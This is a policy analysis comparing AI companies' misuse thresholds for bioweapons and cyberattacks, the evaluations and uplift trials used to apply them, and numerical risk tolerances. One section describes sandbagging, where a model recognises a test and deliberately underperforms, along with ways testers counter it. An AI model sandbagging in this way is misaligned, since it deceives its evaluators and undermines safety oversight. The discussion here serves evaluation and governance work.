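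OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by late November. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the documentation it would require before continuing a large training run. Its *Safety* page, which lists safety announcements, showed no new Preparedness Framework among the items from 7 October to 9 November. The company was still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, according to CNA. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

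OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published thresholds. Version 2 of its framework mostly concerns deployment. During development, it requires security controls for High models, and adds wider safeguards only when a model is Critical or OpenAI expects it to be. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This capability threshold is unusual because it is defined by comparison with an existing model rather than by a dangerous task. Staff can apply it quickly, but it doesn't specify what makes a model at that level dangerous.

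OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decline to release the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model because it doesn't think it can yet trust alignment alone. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour, classifiers and later investigation of users. These stages determine when OpenAI checks a model, but they don't redefine High or Critical.

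At the end of November, OpenAI called for the leading developers to share capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. The proposal aims to keep people in control of systems much cleverer than themselves. Such a general score would be a poor guide to misuse, since two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they know about pathogens.

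### The same threshold with a smaller harm

Comparing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its second framework shows that the definition of severe harm has little effect on where the line falls. OpenAI published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

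The Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, its threshold for severe harm is 40 times as high in deaths and 200 times as high in dollars.

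Tiers 2 and 3 of the Governance Framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity almost word for word, even though a company worried about much smaller harms might be expected to draw the line at a much weaker model. (The second cyber tier adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations.) OpenAI has evidently concluded that the same abilities make a model dangerous at both scales of harm. That could be right for a contagious pathogen, which might kill 60 people or 60,000. It is less plausible for computer attacks, because a fairly ordinary criminal operation can cause a billion dollars of losses.

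The Governance Framework also gives some idea of what OpenAI means by meaningful help. A Tier 1 model, which is below the line, may give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures without being asked. A Tier 2 model gives accurate, detailed answers similar to a conversation with an expert. A non-specialist would struggle to find these answers on the internet, and they lead to successful troubleshooting. The tiers therefore differ in the quality of the help and its results, so a tester who only checked whether the model had written out a protocol could not tell them apart.

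OpenAI writes in the same document that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons and cyberattacks. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for those levels.

### Anthropic's safety levels and their replacement

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level originally paired a degree of danger with a set of precautions. An ASL-2 model might show early signs of dangerous knowledge but provide little that a user couldn't find with a search engine. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

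A revision in October 2024 gave the capability thresholds their own names and used the ASLs to describe the safeguards. A model reached the threshold CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. This threshold required the ASL-3 safeguards. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

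Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now writes periodic risk reports on its models' abilities, the threats they might pose and the protections in place, and sets out planned improvements in a public roadmap. The policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing whenever safeguards are inadequate.

The new weapons thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons:

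- **CB-1** covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to create or obtain and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

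CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High level, but OpenAI requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic requires that they can create or obtain it and also deploy it. The difference could matter because someone who has grown a pathogen in a flask still has to keep it alive and spread it, and may fail at either step.

CB-2 is further from OpenAI's Critical level. A model that enables an expert to make a new bacterium as deadly as anthrax would probably count as Critical at OpenAI, because anthrax is one of the "Class A" agents. But the same model could be below CB-2, because anthrax hardly spreads from person to person and an attack with it would be very unlikely to do more damage than COVID-19, which killed millions.

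The difference is even greater for cyberattacks. Version 3, as Anthropic issued it in February, has no misuse threshold comparable to OpenAI's High and Critical. A company can restrict a model without a written rule requiring it to, but outsiders then have nothing to check the decision against.

### Google DeepMind's expected harm

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the level for weapons if it could significantly assist a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass casualty event. Under version 3, from September 2025, a model reaches the level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The first cyber level uses the same standard for high-impact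 attacks.

Of these thresholds, this one comes closest to the pH of the break-even formula. It also covers facts that OpenAI's High level for biology leaves out, because to judge expected harm, Google DeepMind has to consider how many people would try and how far they would get, as well as how much the model taught them. But Google DeepMind doesn't attach a figure to "severe", so an outsider can't repeat the calculation, and two analysts with the same estimates of probability and deaths could still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

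When a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case. It releases the model only if it judges from the case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with catastrophic outcomes the company wanted to prevent, such as people of low or moderate skill obtaining known biological weapons of medium impact, or a fully automated hack of a large, well-defended company. Meta then described threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked how much a model would contribute to them.

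A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out at least one of these scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would then stop development. A model was High if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling anyone to complete it. Meta would not release a High model until mitigations had brought the risk down to moderate. Meta could release models below the High threshold.

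Meta therefore used the "uniquely" test to decide whether to stop building a model, and the "significant" test to decide whether to keep a finished one from the public. A model could fail the second test without coming close to failing the first. But Meta compared each model with whatever else was available, so both tests became easier to pass whenever somebody else released something similar.

In April 2026 Meta adopted an updated policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with its Muse Spark model. The wording above dates from 2025, when Meta's main releases were still open-weight models.

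### xAI's numerical criterion

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It defined a catastrophic misuse event as one with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Its criterion for releasing a model was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning test requests for help with such weapons. It had a second numerical criterion for loss of control, which allowed a model to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty called MASK.

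The figure of 1 in 20 is better than a word such as "meaningful" because an outsider with the same questions could check it. But it only limits how a model answers a list of questions, and is weak evidence of how likely harm is. A model could fail the test by answering every question, even if everything it said about virology was wrong, while one with expert knowledge would pass if it refused reliably.

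A 5% rate also offers less protection than it seems to if a user can keep trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may close the account first. But how strict a 5% rate is still depends on the number of attempts and on how much damage a single answer can do, and the criterion includes neither.

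### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft rates a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. It must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before deploying the model, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

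Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in the same month. A model crosses its weapons threshold if it could give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-specialist to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and that offers materially more help than other publicly available research and tools. A model crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon will not deploy a model that crosses either threshold without appropriate safeguards.

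The word "reliably" makes Amazon's threshold considerably more permissive than it first appears. A novice who succeeds once in ten attempts has not produced a weapon reliably, but a terrorist group might accept a one-in-ten chance.

### The frameworks compared

The table covers biological and chemical misuse, where the frameworks are easiest to compare.

| Framework | Trigger | Size of harm | Baseline | Consequence | Stated probability |
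|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, High | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of 2021 | Safeguards before external deployment | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the whole synthesis | As above | None stated | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | None |
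| OpenAI, Governance Framework, Tiers 2 and 3 | Same wording as High and Critical | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Tools of 2021 for Tier 2 | No deployment while residual risk is above acceptable levels | None |
| Anthropic, v3, CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic training to make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons | Catastrophic, no figure | 2023 under the previous version | Safeguards, explained in a risk report | None |
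| Anthropic, v3, CB-2 | Significant help for expert-backed teams with novel weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | 2023 under the previous version | Safeguards, explained in a risk report | None |
| Google DeepMind, v3 | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at "severe scale", no figure | None in the threshold | Safety case before release | None |
| Meta, 2025 | High: significant uplift. Critical: uniquely enables a scenario | Catastrophic outcomes, described by type | Whatever else is available | High: no release. Critical: stop development | None |
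| xAI, 2025 | Answers too many restricted queries | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | None | No release until the model meets the criterion | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered, which is not a chance of harm |
| Microsoft, 2025 | High or critical rating | No figure | Whatever else is available | Mitigate to medium or low before deployment | None |
| Amazon, 2025 | Non-specialist can reliably produce and deploy a weapon | No figure | Other public research and tools | Safeguards before deployment | None |

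### One model under several frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at coaching people through laboratory work. It recruits 300 people with basic training in biology and asks them to produce a harmless virus that is about as difficult to make as a known dangerous one. A hundred have only the tools available in 2021, and 4 succeed. Another hundred also have the best models anyone can already download, and 9 succeed. The last hundred have the new model, and 12 succeed. The model doesn't help with spreading the virus. These figures are invented and, for simplicity, treated as the true success rates.

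Under OpenAI's High threshold, the comparison is between 4 and 12. The model has tripled a novice's chance of creating a known threat. That increase would very likely count as meaningful, so OpenAI would have to put safeguards in place before release.

Meta's 2025 framework would compare the 12 people who succeeded with the model to the 9 who succeeded with free models. Because those 9 managed the same task, the model doesn't uniquely enable it. Meta could also reasonably decide that three more successes in a hundred were not significant uplift, and release the model, perhaps with its weights.

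The two companies could draw different conclusions from the same results without disagreeing about any fact, mostly because they use different baselines. If Meta had compared the model with the tools of 2021, it would probably have found significant uplift and withheld the model. If OpenAI had compared it with the free models, it would have had much more trouble judging whether the uplift was "meaningful".

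The result under the other frameworks depends on how each words its threshold. The model is below Amazon's threshold, since a 12% success rate is not reliable and the novices can't deploy what they make. It might also be below Anthropic's CB-1 threshold because the novices can't deploy the virus, although Anthropic could decide that anyone who had made it would find a way to spread it. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on how many people were likely to try and how many deaths would follow. Under xAI's framework, the model would pass if it refused 97% of the restricted queries, regardless of the 12 successes.

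Suppose that only 6 people had succeeded with the new model, against 4 with the tools of 2021. That is an increase of half, or of two percentage points. Reasonable people at OpenAI could disagree about whether it was meaningful, and the definition wouldn't settle the question. AI Lab Watch made a related complaint when version 2 appeared, calling it clearly better than the previous version but "underspecified". The sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be, so in AI Lab Watch's view the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

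The cyber thresholds have the same problem, though their wording sounds more technical. A Critical model must be able to exploit "many" hardened critical systems. The expert-led tests that OpenAI described for Astra involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI cautiously decided that Astra met the threshold, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two targets are not "many".

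There are reasons to leave some of these words vague. Nobody knows which test score corresponds to a real ability to make a weapon, so a precise figure chosen too early could be wrong. It would also give developers a target to stay just below. A phrase such as "meaningful assistance" lets a company respond to evidence that the drafters didn't foresee, as long as the people applying it want to be careful.

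Vagueness about the baseline is harder to defend, because a company loses nothing by stating it exactly. Fixed and moving baselines also each have a predictable problem. Compared with the tools of 2021, almost every strong new model will eventually seem to give meaningful help. OpenAI's High level will then no longer separate one release from another, and nearly everything will depend on the safeguards. A moving baseline allows risk creep. A framework could avoid both problems by reporting both comparisons, which in the example would mean publishing all three numbers (4, 9 and 12).

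## How is it judged that a model has crossed the line?

A company assessing a real model usually has scores on sets of questions, the opinions of some experts and occasionally results from a trial with human participants. It rarely has three clear success rates to compare, so someone has to judge from this mixed evidence whether the model has crossed the line.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one it chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score which suggests that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which considers them along with how sound the tests were and any other evidence. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can then decide that the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory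 study or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

### Why nobody tests the whole task

To find out whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, researchers test parts of the task, or a safer task that resembles it. Asking novices to make a real weapon would be unethical, and any who succeeded would leave with the skill and perhaps the pathogen. One of OpenAI's question sets covers five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, but the model only has to write about them. A laboratory trial can test the hands-on work, but not whether an attacker would get hold of the materials, avoid the police and keep going after months of failure.

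Testers can simulate a cyberattack more realistically than a biological attack because they can copy a network and let the model attack the copy. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user. One exercise imitated the network of a small online retailer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that none of the models tested completed the attack unaided or with hints, though ChatGPT agent and two earlier models usually completed it when given part of the solution as code. Biologists have no equivalent exercise in which a model attempts an entire attack and testers see where it gets stuck.

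### What automated tests can show

Automated tests are easy enough to repeat for every new version of a model, and a company can decide beforehand what score would be worrying. Anthropic has published one such score, for a threshold that concerns AI research rather than misuse. It thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score 85% on a test built from engineering problems the staff had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic (2026).

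A worrying score is harder to define in biology. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent and several other models with human experts on three tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and the comparison came out differently on each.

| Test | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | Average 40% | All the models did better, including the older GPT-4o |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols (108 questions) | Median PhD scientist 42%, expert consensus 54% | ChatGPT agent did best of the models but worse than the median scientist |
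| Obscure practical knowledge about biological threats | 80th-percentile PhD scientist 63%, expert consensus 80% | All the models scored between the two |

OpenAI had not rated GPT-4o High, so it evidently did not think that beating the average expert on the virology questions was enough. A good score shows that the model can answer a well-phrased question correctly, but the High threshold concerns a novice, who has to think of the question, notice if the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

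Scores can also be too high. If a model can search the web, it may find the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI reported a score of 43% for its o3 model on the protocol test, but the score fell after the company did more to remove this effect.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio, an organisation that writes many of these tests, has moved from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, to get closer to the real concern.

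Automated tests are more useful for clearing weak models. If a model can't answer troubleshooting questions even under favourable conditions, it probably can't coach a beginner through an experiment. Under OpenAI's framework, scores below the indicative thresholds are enough reason to stop testing.

### Asking experts to misuse the model

Red-teamers can follow up a promising answer, combine several tasks and try things that no test designer thought of. OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent trained not to refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It did about as well as a specialist on questions of fact and troubleshooting, but was less reliable at using software or carrying out a series of actions.

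The experts thought the model would be most helpful to a graduate student or a researcher with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, because some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

Other specialists tested whether ChatGPT agent could help with new weapons, which would be relevant to the Critical level. They found that it summarised the published literature well but added little to that literature. SecureBio's testers chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

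This evidence is richer than a test score, but it depends on a few people's opinions after a few hours of use. Experts also ask better questions and catch more mistakes than novices do, so a model may be more useful to them than to a novice. Their estimate of how much it would help a novice is a forecast, and forecasts of this kind have since been checked against a real trial.

### A trial with 153 novices

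In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

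For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

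Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they typically succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session.

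The models were less helpful for assembling DNA because they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, and the model gave an 86% probability that the true value was above 1. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

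The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Success was so rare that even a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models gave meaningful help.

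The study also differed from a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could do the tasks separately, which made their work easier. But a determined attacker might practise with the models for longer than the participants' four hours of training, and would not have to stop after eight weeks. The models have also improved since the study. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

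Developers have run their own uplift studies. Anthropic's studies of Claude Opus 4 included trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Such trials are quicker than laboratory trials but don't test the manual work. Hong and colleagues found that most public studies with human participants involved planning or looking up information. The few that tested practical work, including one by Anthropic, were short or had ten or fewer participants.

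### Tests that understate a model's ability

A developer may have a few weeks to find out what a model can do, while an attacker can take as long as they like. OpenAI tries to compensate by testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available software tools. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it should also train the model further on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. It still treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

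Accidents can also lower a score. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product seems to have changed, and the model began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code at length. It then did worse than o3 on two sets of questions. A company that looked only at those scores might have concluded its new model was less dangerous than o3.

A test also becomes less useful for comparing models once they approach the maximum score. Two models that score 98% and 99% on an easy biology test may differ greatly on harder problems. OpenAI had this problem with its standard test of whether models refuse forbidden requests, and wrote a harder one. New tests take time to develop, particularly when experts have to write the questions and others have to answer them for comparison.

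The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and does worse on it than it would in real use. Researchers call this sandbagging. The model might do it deliberately, or training might have taught it to give poor answers whenever a question resembles a weapons test. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. For example, if a model scored 30% on questions about dangerous viruses but 75% on equally difficult questions about harmless ones, testers could assume that it could really score about 75% on the dangerous ones too.

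### Proving uplift and ruling it out

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that whether a model is judged to have crossed the line can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose a framework defines meaningful uplift as a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The trial's best estimate is a 1.4-fold increase, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a more than 2.5-fold increase, so they neither establish nor rule out a doubling.

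If the company has to prove uplift before it treats a model as over the line, these models are below it, because the evidence doesn't establish that they helped. If it instead has to rule out uplift, the same models are over the line, because the interval extends to 2.62, which means a doubling remains possible.

Under a rule-out standard, a company still needs to set a figure for "meaningful" uplift, because otherwise it can't know when it has ruled such uplift out. If the framework had defined meaningful uplift as a tripling, the interval would have excluded it, and the models would have been below the line under either standard.

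Ruling out a doubling would also take a much larger trial. Suppose the models give no help, and 6.6% of people complete the core sequence with or without AI. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and the developer would have to repeat the trial for each substantially better model. A company that insists on this kind of proof will treat nearly every strong model as over the line, whether or not it is dangerous.

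A rule-out standard is more reasonable if crossing the line means adding safeguards than if it means abandoning the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied such a standard in 2025, and both released the models they applied it to with extra safeguards.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 using the acquisition trials, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several sets of biology questions. According to the model's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model could help enough with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards. It therefore released the model with those safeguards, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.

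OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI repeated this reasoning for GPT-5 a few weeks later.

The company's previous models had already been close to the High level, and it was concerned that small improvements like ChatGPT agent's could together bring a model to that level.

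In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the classification as an example of the precaution that is essential for reducing the risks of new technology. But AI Lab Watch said in *ChatGPT Agent* that the model performed much like earlier ones such as o3. If so, OpenAI had already released a model that was nearly as capable without rating it High. The cumulative argument explains why OpenAI had to change its rating at some point, but not why it did so at ChatGPT agent instead of one model earlier.

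A developer may rate a model cautiously even if it believes the model probably isn't dangerous. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make biological or chemical weapons, but it was less sure how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise. It still gave Sonnet 5 the same protections against biological and chemical misuse as the stronger Claude Opus 5.

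### Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It made these two judgments in quite different ways.

For CB-1, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people who have basic training. When discussing Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, Anthropic had written that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed this threshold. Opus 5.5 counts as over the threshold because it matches models that Anthropic couldn't show were under it, although nobody had shown that those models were over it either.

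This makes assessment much easier, because once a company has treated one model as over the line, it can treat every equally or more capable model the same way without another trial. Anthropic also treated the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, but ran only automated tests on it because it was not among the most advanced models.

Anthropic concluded from Opus 5.5's weaknesses that it could not substitute for scarce human experts and was therefore below the CB-2 threshold. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on the tests for novel weapons, and expert red-teamers found that it had the same shortcomings. It struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

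The wording of CB-2 may have changed since February. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, says a model now has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic reportedly called this a clarification. If the summary is accurate, the threshold is now easier to apply but harder to reach.

Outsiders had already questioned how Anthropic reached its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. METR had access to some non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support the claim that the catastrophic risk from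 its models automating research was very low. The findings on weapons, which METR's review didn't cover, also depend on judgements that outsiders can't fully check.

### A single missing step

Anthropic can conclude that a model has reached CB-2 only with evidence that it can replace rare experts through most or all of a weapons project. Finding one essential thing that the model does badly is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Nobody can test the whole project, so the evidence for crossing the threshold will always have gaps, while a weakness is usually easy to find. This biases the result towards "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

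There is a good argument that one missing step is enough to show a model hasn't crossed the line. A weapons project fails if any essential step fails, so a model that can't do one of them can't complete the project. This argument is strong for a lone novice who depends on the model for everything, but weaker for the expert-backed teams that CB-2 is about, because they may be able to do the missing step themselves. For example, a team that already has a new idea doesn't need one from the model, and its experts might notice the errors that other users missed.

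Frameworks could reduce this bias by adding intermediate warning levels below the main thresholds, based on results a company can measure. These might include how many steps of a laboratory task novices complete, how long they take, or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would state in advance what it would do at each level, such as running a larger trial or widening its safeguards.

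The trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates how this would work. AI made no detectable difference to how many participants completed the core sequence. But the researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Depending on the task, there was an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress. A warning level based on progress could have prompted further investigation, even though a threshold based on completion would not have.

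Anthropic's decisions already resemble a system of this kind. It treats both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as lying between CB-1 and CB-2, but gives Opus 5.5 wider safeguards that also restrict some legitimate biology research. Its stated reason is that Sonnet 5.5 is much less capable in this area. If Anthropic published the level at which the wider safeguards begin, outsiders could check whether it applied them consistently, and it would find it harder to move the level after seeing a model's results. Nobody knows exactly where such levels should be, but Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds should be "good, not perfect" so that companies can have them in time.

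### The cost of false alarms

More warning levels would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company develops 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and its warning system has a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous one and a 30% chance of flagging each of the others. On average it would raise about 5.7 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. Staff might start to treat the warnings as a formality, and biologists would keep losing access to useful tools for no good reason.

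Whether this is acceptable depends on what the company does after an alarm. Suppose that each model is worth $2 billion to society and that the dangerous one carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Withholding the dangerous model then has a net value of $8 billion, or $7.2 billion after allowing for the 10% chance that the system misses it. If each false alarm causes a delay costing $0.4 billion, the false alarms cost about $2.3 billion and the system is well worth it. If the company permanently withholds every model that the system flags, the false alarms cost $11.4 billion and society would be better off without the system.

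An early warning should therefore lead to a fairly small step, such as another month of red-teaming or tighter limits on a few kinds of request. A company should want much stronger evidence before it withholds a model altogether.

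## Can "small risk" be stated as a number?

The AI companies' frameworks describe risk with words such as "meaningful" and "severe", but regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and dangerous cargo give a number for the chance of disaster they will accept. To do the same, an AI company would need a numerical risk threshold, or tolerance, and an estimate of the model's risk that is good enough to compare with that threshold.

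### Tolerances in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several regulators. The last two rows of the table come from a Sandia National Laboratories survey that they cite.

| Regulator | What the limit covers | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, per flight-hour | 1 in 1 billion | No second limit |
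| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| UK Health and Safety Commission | An accident in transporting dangerous substances that kills 1,000 people, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment | An accident at a fixed installation or in a tunnel that kills 1,000 people, per year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

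Regulators largely agree on the limit for risk to an individual. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplaces, and the international agencies for atomic energy and shipping all use 1 in 1 million a year. Regulators agree much less about disasters. The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. The two regulators cover different activities, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

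The units matter as much as the numbers. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years. An AI developer would also have to choose a unit, such as a year of a model's availability. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning. But a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a one-year limit could miss the harm. American nuclear regulators consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. A hosted model has users worldwide, so its limit may have to cover harm anywhere.

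Regulators also had something to compare their industries with. The Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, and America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal. Shipping regulators used the ratio of deaths to benefits in aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record. It is much less clear which industry has benefits comparable to those of a general-purpose AI model.

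### Lower odds for larger death tolls

Many regulators set a separate limit for accidents that kill several people at once. They often draw it as an F/N curve, with the number of deaths (N) along the bottom and the yearly frequency of such accidents (F) up the side. The curve slopes downwards because regulators require larger accidents to be less frequent.

How steeply the permitted chance should fall as the number of deaths rises is a value judgement. If it falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the expected number of deaths stays the same. The break-even chance falls at this rate because it equals the benefit divided by the harm.

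The Dutch nuclear limit falls faster as the number of deaths rises. The limit is a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, and it is divided by N² for an accident that kills N times as many.

| Deaths in one accident | Permitted chance per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

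A death in an accident that kills 1,000 therefore counts 100 times as much as a death in an accident that kills 10. A regulator might defend this weighting because a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and damage a whole region. But a country that followed the rule strictly could spend heavily to prevent one large accident while many more people died in small ones.

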